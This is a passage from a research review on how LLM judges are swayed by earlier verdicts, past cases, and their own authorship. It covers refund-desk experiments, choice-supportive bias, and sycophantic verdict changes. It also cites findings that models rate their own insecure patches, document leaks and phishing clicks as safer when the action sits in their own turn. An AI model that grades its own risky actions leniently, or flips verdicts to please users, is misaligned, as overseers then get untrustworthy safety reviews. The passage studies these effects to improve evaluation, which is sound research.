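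Temkit also tested whether the position of the skewed turns matters. Nano and Llama judged the code items after 50 turns, of which 45 were evenly split and five were skewed toward "no". The score was −0.36 with the skewed turns at the start, −0.39 at the end and −0.38 when they were spread throughout. Temkit concludes that five biased turns are enough wherever they appear.

The trivia experiment undermines this conclusion. In it, the same two models scored −0.30 and −0.45 (about −0.38 on average) on the same items after 50 evenly split turns with no block of skewed turns. Adding five skewed turns made no visible difference wherever they were placed, so the test can't show whether position matters when a run of verdicts does have an effect of its own.

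### Borderline items

The effect is larger on items where the model is uncertain, regardless of sign. The average score was −0.041 (d = −0.15) on items where a model gave the same answer in all ten fresh runs, and it was −0.135 (d = −0.36) on the items where its answers varied most.

Temkit also reports a correlation of 0.47 between a model's uncertainty about an item and the size of the change in its answers. That figure is probably too high. If a judge approves an item half the time, its approval rates in two sets of ten runs will differ by about 18 points on average through chance alone. Uncertain items would therefore show larger changes even if history had no effect. The average scores don't have this problem, because chance movements up and down cancel.

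A model that is unanimous in a fresh context, giving the same verdict every time, can still change that verdict after a run of earlier ones. Nano reversed its unanimous verdicts on all five comments in the appendix. Unanimous cases also outnumbered the most uncertain ones by 14 to 1, so they account for about 70% of the net shift even though their average shift is smaller. Human labels don't help much in finding the vulnerable items. In 79% of the cases involving an item that Temkit had labeled ambiguous, the model gave the same answer all ten times.

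Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, found a similar dependence on difficulty when judges graded 25 items in one prompt. They sorted the same 2,000 items into different random batches and compared the verdicts of five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. On two ambiguous tasks, spotting harmful comments and grading short answers, 11–22% of decisions changed with the batch. Rewording the instruction or renaming the items' labels changed fewer decisions, by at least 6.5 percentage points. On an easier task, deciding whether a review was favorable, only 2.9–3.9% of decisions changed with the batch. Models with 14 to 32 billion parameters changed 6–15% of their decisions on the ambiguous tasks.

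Overall accuracy barely fell, because the batches moved some verdicts toward the human labels and others away from them. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss the effect. The changes were partly systematic, since even a majority vote over fifteen random batches disagreed with the verdict on the item alone in 8.4–17.8% of cases. Temkit's balanced histories also made verdicts differ systematically from those given on the item alone.

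### Batches in which the judge writes the earlier verdicts

In a batch like this, the judge produces the earlier verdicts itself, which is closer to ordinary use than Temkit's prepared histories. Xie and Alanwar tested whether those verdicts affect later ones independently of the items they belong to, by editing the text partway through an answer. Replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of its later decisions, and replacing the other items' texts changed 9–26%. These rates don't distinguish shifts toward the earlier verdicts from shifts away from them.

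Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, measure whether a verdict makes the same verdict more or less likely on the next item. They gave three judges the same 30 research proposals in a single prompt, in 200 random orders, and asked them to accept or reject each one. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9).

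Part of this gap could arise because every batch contains the same 30 proposals, so once the judge has accepted a good one, the remaining 29 are slightly worse on average. If verdicts depended only on the proposals, this would produce a gap of at most 1/29, or 3.4 points. That is more than half the gap Li and Ding observed, but below the lower end of their interval.

Their statistical model deals with the problem by estimating a separate quality for each proposal. In this model, an acceptance still makes the next acceptance less likely for all three judges (Gemini, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5). For Claude, each of the three preceding verdicts had this effect. The estimates also show that some batches were stricter overall, so a judge can be lenient throughout a batch even though each acceptance slightly lowers the chance of the next.

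The first proposal in a batch, with no verdict before it, could also do worse than one that followed a rejection. Temkit's scores, interpreted using the formula, show a similar pattern, with approval lowest when there are no earlier verdicts and highest after rejections. The match is imperfect because the first proposal in Li and Ding's batches already had 29 others beside it in the prompt. Their design also doesn't separate a reaction to the last verdict from a reaction to the quality of the last proposal.

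Yao and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in a smaller experiment. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided three clear-cut requests and then a borderline one in the same conversation. It approved the borderline request 9.4 percentage points less often after three requests that deserved approval than after three that deserved denial. With 32 borderline requests, the 95% interval ran from 26.8 points less often to 5.4 points more often, so the result is compatible with a sizeable contrast effect or with none.

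## Experiments that separate the recorded decision from the case

The work a judge has approved is usually good, so the batching experiments of Temkit and Li and Ding measure only the net effect of the earlier decisions and the earlier cases. To measure each effect separately, an experimenter has to change the decisions while keeping the cases the same, and then change the cases without showing any decisions.

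### Threshold priming

Research on search engines provided early evidence that the quality of earlier items affects later ratings. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had four models rate the relevance of passages to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3. Each prompt contained a batch of passages. Human assessors had rated the last four or eight passages 2, and the ones before them either all 3 or all 0. The team ran 20 trials for each of ten queries.

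The later passages usually scored lower after highly relevant ones. In batches with eight passages in each part, GPT-4o's scores for the same passages averaged about 1.3 after highly relevant passages and 2.1 after irrelevant ones. Scores from GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-13B shifted in the same direction in every batch setting. Chen and colleagues call this effect threshold priming, a term from research on human assessors, because the earlier passages seem to set a threshold for the later ones.

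Llama-2-70B behaved this way only in the shortest batches. With four early passages and eight later ones it showed no reliable difference, and with eight of each it scored the later passages slightly higher after highly relevant ones. This reversal is only weak evidence that the model assimilates, because it averaged about 0.05 points over the ten queries and barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and two of the queries showed a clear difference in the usual direction.

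The models wrote all their scores in one answer, so their earlier scores were in the context when they scored the later passages, and the experiment can't separate the effect of those scores from the effect of the passages. A model that had just read four excellent passages had probably also just written several 3s. If those high scores pulled the next ones up, the contrast with the passages themselves must have been larger than the measured gap.

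In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to shrink the gap by instructing models to imitate people with particular personalities. A persona high in openness reduced it in all eight batch settings for Llama-3-70B but in only two of eight for GPT-3.5. For Llama-3-8B, a highly agreeable persona reduced it in eight settings and a disagreeable one in five, which makes it doubtful that the personality itself is responsible. They did not check whether the personas made the ratings more accurate.

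### Changing the decisions and the facts separately

Yao and colleagues designed their refund-desk experiment to separate the influence of the recorded decision from that of the case. One team member paraphrased nine public policies, including those of Steam, Airbnb and the US tax authority, into five or six numbered rules each, and wrote 310 requests meant to be close calls. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request four times without past cases. The team kept the 65 requests that the model approved one, two or three times out of four.

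The same person then wrote six past cases for every request by copying it and changing one to five details. Under the rules, three of the six should be approved and three denied. Three human annotators who saw only the policy and the facts later reached the same answer as the writer on all 20 past cases they checked.

In one request, a customer asks Steam to refund a cooperative survival game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, because an update removed the online mode that the store had advertised. The policy guarantees a refund within 14 days and under two hours of play, and leaves other requests to discretion. In the past cases that deserve approval, the customer had played for less than two hours. The past cases that deserve denial are weaker than this request in some decisive way, such as one in which the customer had bought the game 200 days earlier and played it for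 120 hours.

DeepSeek approved the Steam request in one of six runs without past cases. It approved the request in none of six runs when the context included the three past cases that didn't deserve refunds, correctly recorded as denied. When the team changed only those three recorded decisions to "approve", DeepSeek approved the request in all six runs. In one of those runs, DeepSeek cited the similar past cases in its stated reason.

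In the full experiment, DeepSeek received each kind of past case with approvals, with denials and with no decision. Each figure below is DeepSeek's approval rate for new requests over 390 decisions (65 requests, six tries each).

| Decision recorded on the three past cases | Past cases that deserve approval | Past cases that deserve denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
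| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

The label effect is the difference between the top and bottom rows, averaged over the two columns:

$$\frac{(44.1 - 5.6) + (73.6 - 28.7)}{2} = \frac{38.5 + 44.9}{2} = 41.7 \text{ points}$$

Its 95% interval is 31.3 to 52.0. The facts effect, calculated from the middle row, where no decisions are visible, is 33.1 − 59.2, or about −26 points (interval −40.0 to −12.8). Past cases that deserved approval made DeepSeek less likely to approve the new request. The label effect was positive and the facts effect negative in all nine policies.

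The past cases resemble the request so closely that DeepSeek might sometimes have mistakenly decided one of them instead of the request. Yao and colleagues searched DeepSeek's stated reasons for details that appeared only in the past cases and found them in 48 of 2,340 decisions. Removing those decisions did not change the conclusions.

### What accurate records conceal

An accurate record shows approvals for good cases and denials for bad ones. A test that used only accurate records would therefore compare 44.1% with 28.7%. The 15.4-point difference looks like mild assimilation but doesn't reveal the two much larger effects behind it.

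The sum is exact if we measure the facts effect in the rows where the decisions are visible. Good past cases lowered approval by 29.5 points in the top row and by 23.1 in the bottom row, an average of 26.3. Subtracting that average from the label effect gives 41.7 − 26.3 = 15.4.

When the records are wrong, the two effects add up instead of cancelling. DeepSeek approved 73.6% of requests next to bad cases recorded as approved, and 5.6% next to good cases recorded as denied. The 68.0-point difference is the sum of the two effects, 41.7 and 26.3 points. A wrongly approved refund is therefore especially likely to cause further approvals, because its recorded decision makes approval more likely and its weak facts make the new request look strong. This is a reason to re-check stored decisions, which Yao and colleagues also tried.

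The middle row also shows that recorded denials had a larger effect than recorded approvals. Compared with no decision, a recorded approval raised the approval rate by 11 to 14 points, while a recorded denial lowered it by 28 to 31. This is better evidence than Temkit's that rejections have a stronger effect, because the past cases here stay the same and only the decision changes. The difference may not hold for other kinds of judging. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), which studies the labels on worked examples in a judge's prompt, also finds an uneven effect but describes the risk only as inflated verdicts.

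The experiment's one weak point is that it treats the decision and the facts as separate influences, but a judge could react to the mismatch when a bad case carries an approval. Xie and Alanwar found signs of this when they edited batches partway through an answer. Replacing both the earlier verdicts and their texts with those of another batch changed 9–22% of decisions. In seven of ten combinations of model and task, replacing both changed fewer decisions than replacing either one alone. Where the two influences interacted most strongly, mismatched verdicts and texts typically left the model closer to undecided.

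DeepSeek's highest and lowest approval rates, 73.6% and 5.6%, both came from mismatched records, so the mismatch did not simply make it less decisive. The label effect was similar for good past cases (38.5 points) and bad ones (44.9 points). But the interval on that 6.4-point difference runs from about 40 points in one direction to 27 in the other, so the label effect could still depend substantially on whether the past case was good or bad.

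### Other models and made-up policies

GPT-5.6 Luna showed both effects on the same 65 requests, with a label effect of 32.7 points and a facts effect of −21.0 points. Yao and colleagues also tested 34 requests under the policies of six invented organizations, which could not have appeared in any model's training data. On these requests, the label effect was 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The team did not measure Haiku's facts effect.

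DeepSeek's figures are probably the largest partly because the team chose requests on which DeepSeek's answers varied. Most of the 65 requests were not close calls for Luna. Without past cases, it gave the same answer in all six tries on 45 of them. Changing the recorded decisions still changed Luna's approval rate by 27.2 points on those 45, compared with 45.0 points on the other 20.

### Past cases that are not near-copies

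A real refund desk will often have no near-copy of a new request on file. To test this situation, Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek the past cases written for a different request under the same policy. They also reran the original near-copies for comparison.

| Past cases shown | Label effect (95% interval) | Facts effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of the request | 42.7 (31.5 to 53.4) | −29.0 (−42.8 to −15.2) |
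| Near-copies of another request | 9.0 (0.0 to 16.5) | −22.3 (−34.8 to −9.3) |

Most of the label effect disappeared, but the facts effect was nearly as large as before. The drop in the label effect seems reasonable, since a decision about a different complaint is a poor guide to this one. It is harder to see why the quality of that other complaint should still matter so much.

The published averages imply that, with decisions visible, good cases from another request lowered approval by about 16 points, more than enough to offset the effect of the recorded decisions. With an accurate record of such cases, DeepSeek would be about 7 points less likely to approve after approvals than after denials. For near-copies, the same calculation makes it about 17 points more likely. A judge could therefore show assimilation or contrast depending on how closely the earlier cases resemble the new one, even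 if decisions and facts always affect it in the same directions.

This may explain why Temkit's and Li and Ding's results lean toward contrast. In those experiments, the earlier items are usually unrelated to the new one, and the earlier verdicts, which are either accurate or written by the judge itself, match the items' quality at least roughly. However, the 7-point estimate is uncertain, and the tasks differ a lot.

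Another test replaced the near-copies with clear-cut cases under the invented policies. The facts again had a larger effect than the decisions. The label effect was 15 to 23 points, depending on how the cases reached the model, and the facts effect was −29 to −34 points.

### Requests that are not close calls

Yao and colleagues also tested 72 requests outside the original selection. DeepSeek had decided nearly all of these consistently across four earlier tries. The label effect was 4.0 points for these requests and 11.5 points for the 65 borderline ones in the same run. The team then regrouped all the requests by how DeepSeek decided them in the new run when it saw no past cases. The effect was −0.3 points for requests it always denied and 9.8 points for those it always approved, though the second figure is too uncertain to rule out zero.

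Recorded decisions may still matter in clear cases. Every past case in this test came from another request, and such cases have little effect even on close calls. Nobody has tested DeepSeek's clear cases using near-copies of them as the past cases, but Luna's 27-point shift on requests that it otherwise decided consistently suggests that the effect could be sizeable.

Sometimes the correct answer follows from a calculation, such as checking the number of days since a purchase against a 14-day limit. On 24 requests like this, DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time without past cases, 93.8% with three correctly decided past cases, and 81.2% with the same three cases decided wrongly. The wrong decisions did not make it less accurate than having no past cases. With so few requests, the 12.5-point gap between correct and wrong decisions is compatible with no effect (interval −1.5 to 31.9).

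### How the past cases reach the model

Programs can pass past cases to a model as a user message, as a message attributed to the model itself, or as the output of a lookup tool. On the invented policies, DeepSeek's label effect was 43.4 points with the user message, 46.3 with the model's message and 40.8 with the tool output. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the facts effect hardly varied either.

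In the version with the message in the model's own name, DeepSeek appeared to be passing on records from a database. Nothing in the conversation implied that it had made the decisions, so the result shows only that the type of message matters little, not whether DeepSeek is committed to its own earlier decisions.

Letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the label effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points. Part of this reduction may have come from fewer requests being close calls, rather than from more careful use of the records. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved 54.4% of the requests with reasoning off but only 25.0% with reasoning on.

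In the test where three clear-cut requests preceded a borderline one in the same conversation, DeepSeek made the earlier decisions itself. It decided all 768 earlier requests as the rules required, approving the good cases and denying the bad ones. The uncertain shift of −9.4 points is therefore the net effect of the decisions and the cases together, like the 15.4 points for accurate records of near-copies.

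The sign of the result is what we would expect if the earlier decisions had a weak influence because the earlier requests were not near-copies of the later ones. The result doesn't show that a model's own decisions influence it less than other people's do, because no version of the test attributed the same decisions to somebody else.

### Why good past cases lower approval

Yao and colleagues consider two explanations for the facts effect. Good past cases may draw attention to what the new request lacks. For example, three hours of play stands out next to three customers who each played for less than two hours, even though the policy allows a discretionary refund. Alternatively, good cases may raise the standard, so that an average request looks weak beside them whatever its particular shortcomings.

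Neither explanation shows whether DeepSeek's decisions get worse. If the rules make the missing feature decisive, noticing it makes the judge more accurate, and good past cases should lower approval mainly for requests that deserve denial.

To check, the three annotators judged 40 of the 65 requests from the written policy alone. They agreed on approval for 19 and denial for 20, and found too little information to decide the last one. The facts effect was −24.6 points on the requests they would approve and −23.3 on those they would deny. So good past cases also pushed DeepSeek away from the human answer, and the effect can't be purely a correction. The groups are small, though, and the interval on the difference between them extends about 25 points in each direction, so the effect could be considerably stronger in one group.

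A judge may notice a gap and give it too much weight, or it may raise its standard without noticing any gap. Both explanations predict lower approval even where humans would approve, so we can't use the annotations to determine which is right.

Another comparison shows that the effect comes mainly from the good near-copies, but it doesn't decide between the two explanations either. The team used the approval rate after the lookup tool returned no past cases as a baseline. Good near-copies without decisions lowered approval by 22.3 points. Bad ones raised it by 6.7 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Both explanations allow for a rise beside bad cases, since a weak case can highlight a request's strengths as well as lower the standard for approval.

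A better test would use past cases that deserve approval for reasons unrelated to the new request's shortcomings. For the Steam customer, these would be refunds granted under a rule that has nothing to do with playing time. Such cases wouldn't show what the request lacks, so any drop in approval would have to come from the judge applying a stricter standard. The past cases borrowed from other requests rarely meet this condition, because requests under the same policy tend to depend on the same few rules. Only four of the 65 requests received good past cases with no such overlap, which is too few to give an answer.

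## Experiments that show a model its own earlier answer or action

The experiments so far can't show whether a judge gives a verdict extra weight because it made that verdict itself, since none of them attributed the same verdict once to the judge and once to somebody else. Two other experiments come closer. In one, a model answers a factual question, then answers it again with its first answer in view. In the other, a model rates an action it has just taken.

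### Asking the same question twice

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities. Each question offered two latitudes, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The model answered about three in four correctly.

A second prompt then repeated the question and asked for a final answer. In half of the versions the model could see its first answer ("My answer is b"), and in the other half "xx" replaced the letter. The prompt also included advice from a second model, which was fictitious, so the team could choose its answers and accuracy freely. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its answer blanked out. The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as a figure from 50% (guessing) to 100%. The team tested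 every question in all 36 combinations.

The hidden version, which leaves out the model's original answer, is the baseline. It isn't quite a fresh context, because it still indicates that something has replaced the answer. The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Against the first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
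| None | about 12% | 0% |
| For the first answer | near 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The figure of about 12% follows from the other averages. Its row gives the cleanest comparison because, without advice, the model has no new reason to change its answer. When it couldn't see its first answer, it still gave a different one about one time in eight, because the team sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0 and some questions were close calls. Showing the first answer removed this variation completely. GPT-4o, tested on a harder set with the two latitudes closer together, changed its answer 35.2% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 0.7% of the time when it was shown. Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they could see them.

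Seeing its first answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to each option, rescaled to match how often the model was right. When the answer was hidden and the model got no advice, its confidence was almost exactly what it should have been. Showing the answer made it 0.21 too high, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

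Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, psychologists' term for people's tendency to look back on their own choices too favorably. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* adapts tasks from human studies to 19 models and also reports evaluations that favor a model's initial choice. A judge with this bias would confirm nearly all its borderline verdicts when asked to check them, so the confirmations would be no evidence that the verdicts were right.

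### Copying, trust in the prompt, or loyalty

The simplest explanation is that the model copies the visible letter without rereading the question. The team tested this with a trivial task, picking the even number out of two, which the model always got right. In one version, they replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model changed this wrong answer in 74.5% of trials, but changed its real answer in only 8.8%.

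So the model reads the question again. But the task was so easy that the result is weak evidence of what the model does when it is unsure, as it often was about latitudes. It could still copy the visible answer then. The model also kept a quarter of the wrong answers, though the adviser may have supported some of them.

Another possibility is that models trust the prompt over what they learned in training. To test this, the team invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the first answer were both in the context. The model changed its answer in 17.2% of trials when the first answer was shown and 33.2% when it was hidden, close to the original result.

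The third control, which bears most directly on commitment, described the first answer in the prompt as the work of another language model of similar size. The final answer differed from the first in 33.2% of trials when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so seeing it no longer had a detectable effect. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model sticks to an answer only if the answer is its own.

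This is the best evidence for commitment in any of these experiments, but the new prompt did more than attribute the answer to another model. It also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and then introduced an adviser with a stated accuracy. The original prompt had no such warning about the model's own answer. A sensible reader would give less weight to an answer of unknown quality, whoever it came from.

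The result is also suspiciously complete, because if commitment adds to ordinary anchoring, removing authorship should still leave the anchoring. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that scores with no named author shifted seven of eight judges. Perhaps a choice between two letters doesn't produce anchoring the way a score does, or perhaps the warning suppressed both the anchoring and the commitment. The paper reports this control only for its main model.

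### Advice against the first answer

The same experiment also found an opposite tendency. Although the models stuck to their answers when they received no advice, they gave too much weight to advice that contradicted those answers.

The standard of comparison is Bayes' rule, which gives the confidence that a perfectly rational reader would have after hearing the advice. Suppose the model is 80% sure of option B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks A. The model's confidence in B should become

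$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

which is a drop of 17 points, and B remains the better bet. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes. In this example, that would be a drop of about 43 points, to 37%, and the model would switch to A. Advice in favor of the first answer had only 1.1 times the proper effect.

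Even when the prompt said that the adviser was right 50% of the time, which made the advice worthless, the model switched its answer in more than half of the cases where its initial confidence was below 0.77.

Kumaran and colleagues call this hypersensitivity to contradiction, but in the hidden version the model couldn't see its own answer, so it couldn't tell that anybody had contradicted it. The figure of 2.58 measures how heavily the model relied on advice that went against its own leaning. When the first answer was visible, the ratio was still 2.0 after a correction for the boost in confidence from seeing that answer.

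The two biases partly offset each other, so hiding the model's first answer removed one and left nothing to counter the other. After opposing advice, the model's confidence in that answer was 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden and 0.09 too high when it was shown. This suggests that giving a judge a fresh context removes the influence of its earlier verdict, but not that of an author's rebuttal or a colleague's opinion in the same prompt.

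A user's bare opinion can have a similar effect. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) gave models short first-person accounts and wrote the model's first verdict themselves, using "wrong" in one run and "acceptable" in another. The user then made a neutral remark, stated an opinion or questioned the verdict, and the model gave a second verdict. For an account of putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, Hermes-3's probability of abandoning the first verdict was 12% after a neutral remark and 94% after the user stated the opposite opinion.

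### Rating an action in the model's own turn

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied models that check their own actions. Coding assistants, for example, often write a change to a program and then review it. The team had ten models rate code changes for correctness or risk, and rate actions taken on a computer, such as forwarding a confidential document.

Each action appeared in up to three formats. In the baseline, it was part of a user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and the rating in a single response.

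All ten models rated actions more favorably in at least some settings when the actions were in their own turn. In one setting, they became five times more likely to approve an insecure patch. Some individual ratings reversed completely. For example, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the disclosure was in its own turn. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the study, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after doing it than when judging the click in isolation.

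These shifts matter most if they make it harder to tell good work from bad. A judge that adds a point to every rating still ranks the work correctly, and a higher pass mark solves the problem. Khullar and colleagues therefore calculated the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen good patch (one that passes the project's tests) gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

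In the baseline format, GPT-5's ratings of its own patches had an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Given 100 pairs, each with one good and one bad patch, GPT-5 would rank about one pair in the wrong order at baseline and about 11 in the same-turn format.

The loss occurred because the ratings of bad patches rose more than those of good ones. This may be partly because a patch already rated 9 can't be rated much higher. Either way, no single pass mark separates the two groups as well as before. The baseline of 0.99 is very high for a model that can't run the tests, so the bad patches were probably easy to spot. The loss could be bigger or smaller with subtler bugs.

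### Whether the model really produced the action

The team tested whether models give kinder ratings simply because the question comes in the user's next message rather than in a new conversation. If so, it shouldn't matter who wrote the patch, so they placed one model's patches in another model's turn. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even when the patches appeared as its own earlier work.

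That comparison involves two different raters, and Claude may just be less prone to the bias. Better evidence comes from a grid in which the models rated each other's patches as well as their own. The increase from baseline was largest when a model rated its own patches, for both correctness and harmfulness.

If a model's own patch gets a bigger rating boost than another model's patch in the same position, the text of the patch must cause the difference, since the model has no other record of having written it. The style may be familiar, or the model may misunderstand the task in the same way when it rates the patch as when it wrote it. A shared misunderstanding can't explain the whole bias, because GPT-5 rated its own patches accurately in a new conversation. The bias seems to require both that the model's work is recognizable and that it appears in the model's own turn.

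This isn't true of every task. The computer-use scenarios came from a prepared dataset, so the models had not chosen those actions, but their ratings still shifted. The paper is inconsistent about prepared essays on ethical questions. Its text says that models more often judged an essay less harmful when it appeared as their own, but its ranking shows that seven of the ten models became more critical.

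Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models that corrected an error in someone else's text often missed the same error in their own output. On two sets of mathematics problems, models produced 74% and 180% more correction markers, words such as "wait" or "but", when the error was in external text. Adding "Wait" after the models' own errors led them to correct more of those errors. This suggests that the effect comes as much from a model's tendency to continue an unfinished answer as from favoring its own text. In Khullar and colleagues' previous-turn format, the answer is finished and the user explicitly asks for a rating, so that tendency is a less likely explanation there.

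Khullar and colleagues varied Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget and found that larger budgets did not consistently reduce the bias.

### Telling a model whose work it is

Khullar and colleagues also tested whether telling the model who wrote the insecure patch changed its rating. They kept the patch in the user's message and said that the model had written it, said that another model had written it, or did not name an author. Each model's average ratings in these three conditions were usually within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Moving the patch from the user's message to the model's own turn made a much larger difference.

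Half a point is small next to those shifts but not negligible. It is the same share of the scale as the 0.25-point drop that a failing prior score caused in Llama-3.2-3B on Kapetanovic and colleagues' five-point scale.

In other experiments, telling a model who wrote a text mattered more. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, had seven models answer multiple-choice questions from 57 school and professional subjects. When a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option, which the same model had written in a separate session after being told to defend that option. They presented the argument either without naming an author or with a note saying that the model had produced this reasoning earlier, when asked the same question.

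The note made all seven models abandon correct answers more often, raising the average rate from 48.7% to 55.7%. The increase was 18.7 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 7.0 for GPT-5.1 and only 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, which abandoned 97% of its correct answers even without the note.

This is an odd kind of loyalty, because the model had also given the correct answer itself, a moment earlier in the same conversation. The note may also have worked as evidence, since a model that learns it once argued for option C has some reason to think the question is harder than it looked. The note left out that somebody had told the model to argue for C.

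Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, did a similar test with judgments. They asked eight models to rate 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale and recorded each model's usual answer. Then they presented each dilemma again with a different answer, which they said the model itself, the user or another AI had given earlier. They counted the planted answer as successful if the model now gave it a higher probability than its usual one. Models were generally more influenced by a position presented as their own, and Wang and Koch attribute this to the word "your".

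A possible but untested explanation for the disagreement with Khullar and colleagues is that the authorship labels were attached to different kinds of content. The model can inspect all of a patch, whoever wrote it. An answer to a moral dilemma is a bare opinion, so the model has nothing to inspect except its source. This would also fit the third control in Kumaran and colleagues' study, where changing the stated author removed the effect of a one-letter answer. An earlier verdict such as "2.0" is a bare opinion too, so telling the judge that it gave that verdict could influence it more than the patch experiment suggests.

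### What carries over to judges

Kumaran and colleagues' result is most relevant when a judge sees the same item twice in one conversation, for example when a user asks it to double-check a rejection. But their questions have a single-letter correct answer, whereas a judge applies criteria and often gives reasons. In Khullar and colleagues' study, the model rates its own work, but a judge that reconsiders an essay wrote only the earlier verdict, not the essay.

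The planted verdicts in Huang and Cai's study are closer to this case because they concern somebody else's conduct. Planting both verdicts makes it possible to test whether they affect the model's later answers. A model that ignored the planted verdict and said "wrong" with probability p would abandon "wrong" with probability 1 − p and "acceptable" with probability p, which averages 50% for any p. At the end of its first stage of training, OLMo-3 7B abandoned 46% of its planted verdicts after a neutral remark, so they had almost no effect on it.

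Hermes-3's 12% on the peanut account is far below 50%. If that figure averages over both planted verdicts, as the study's measure does, the model kept even "acceptable" at least 76% of the time. Hermes-3 did worse here than Gemma did on even numbers, where Gemma overturned most of its planted errors. This suggests that a bad verdict may be harder to overturn when no simple check exposes it. Huang and Cai call the tendency to keep a planted verdict "commitment", but their measure would also detect ordinary anchoring, because they never attribute the same verdict to anyone else.

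The benefit of moving a review to a fresh context could be modest. Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported that models found more of the errors in their own work when they reviewed it in a new session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalyzed the data, which cover 30 pieces of work with 150 known errors. It compared F1, a score that combines the share of real errors found with the share of complaints that were justified. F1 was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the same one, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.26). The new session also hid the original request from the reviewer, which may have made its task harder. Both scores are low enough that the reviewers must have missed most errors or raised many false alarms, which left little room for a bias to make the reviews worse.

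### A cleaner test of authorship

To isolate commitment, an experimenter could have the judge under study and another model each review a set of borderline items many times, using a fresh context each time. For each item, the experimenter would then pick one review from each model so that the two give the same verdict for similar reasons. For the upload feature from the first section, both reviews might give a 2.0 and cite the missing tests.

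The judge would then score the item again with one of these reviews in its context.

| Who really wrote the review | Presented as the judge's own | Presented as a colleague's | No author given |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | Real authorship | Authorship denied | Authorship absent |
| Another model | False authorship | Another's review, correctly labeled | Authorship absent |

A final condition with no earlier review would provide the baseline. Suppose the judge approves the upload feature 45% of the time at baseline, 30% after a colleague's rejection and 20% after the same rejection presented as its own. Anchoring would account for 15 percentage points of the drop and commitment for another 10.

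The two rows can differ only if the review includes reasons. If the earlier verdict is just the word "reject", a real rejection and a planted one put the same text in the context, so the model can't tell them apart, and only how the verdict is presented can matter. With written reasons, the judge might recognize its own style or find its own arguments more convincing, as the models in Khullar and colleagues' study may have done with their own patches.

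Borderline items also let the experimenter compare the effects of real approvals and real rejections of the same item, without planting a verdict. If the judge approves an item on half of its runs, chance determines which verdict a particular run produces.

An earlier verdict can be presented as the judge's own by placing it in the judge's turn or by stating that the judge gave it. The experiment should vary these separately, since Khullar and colleagues found that placement had a large effect and the statement had little effect. Yao and colleagues detected no difference between types of turn, but they never told the model that the past cases were its own decisions. The prompt should also describe both authors' reliability in the same way, or not at all, to avoid the problem of unknown accuracy in Kumaran and colleagues' control.

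The experimenter would need to check that the judge accepts the false attributions. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that some recent models can tell when somebody has inserted text into their earlier turns. Models also often returned to their own view without reporting anything unusual. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether they noticed the insertion, while a mismatch with their preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their own answer. A weak effect of false authorship could therefore mean that the judge isn't committed to its verdicts, or that it didn't believe the verdict was its own. The experimenter could help distinguish these cases by using a separate copy of the conversation to ask the judge who wrote the review, so that the question can't influence the score.

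The number of items matters more than the number of calls. With 65 borderline requests, Yao and colleagues could measure the label effect to within about 10 points either way. The commitment effect may well be smaller than 10 points. Measuring it to within 5 points would take about 260 items if the results varied as much from item to item. Telling the judge that its earlier verdict had turned out badly would test escalation instead.

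## Measurements inside the model and the explanations they bear on

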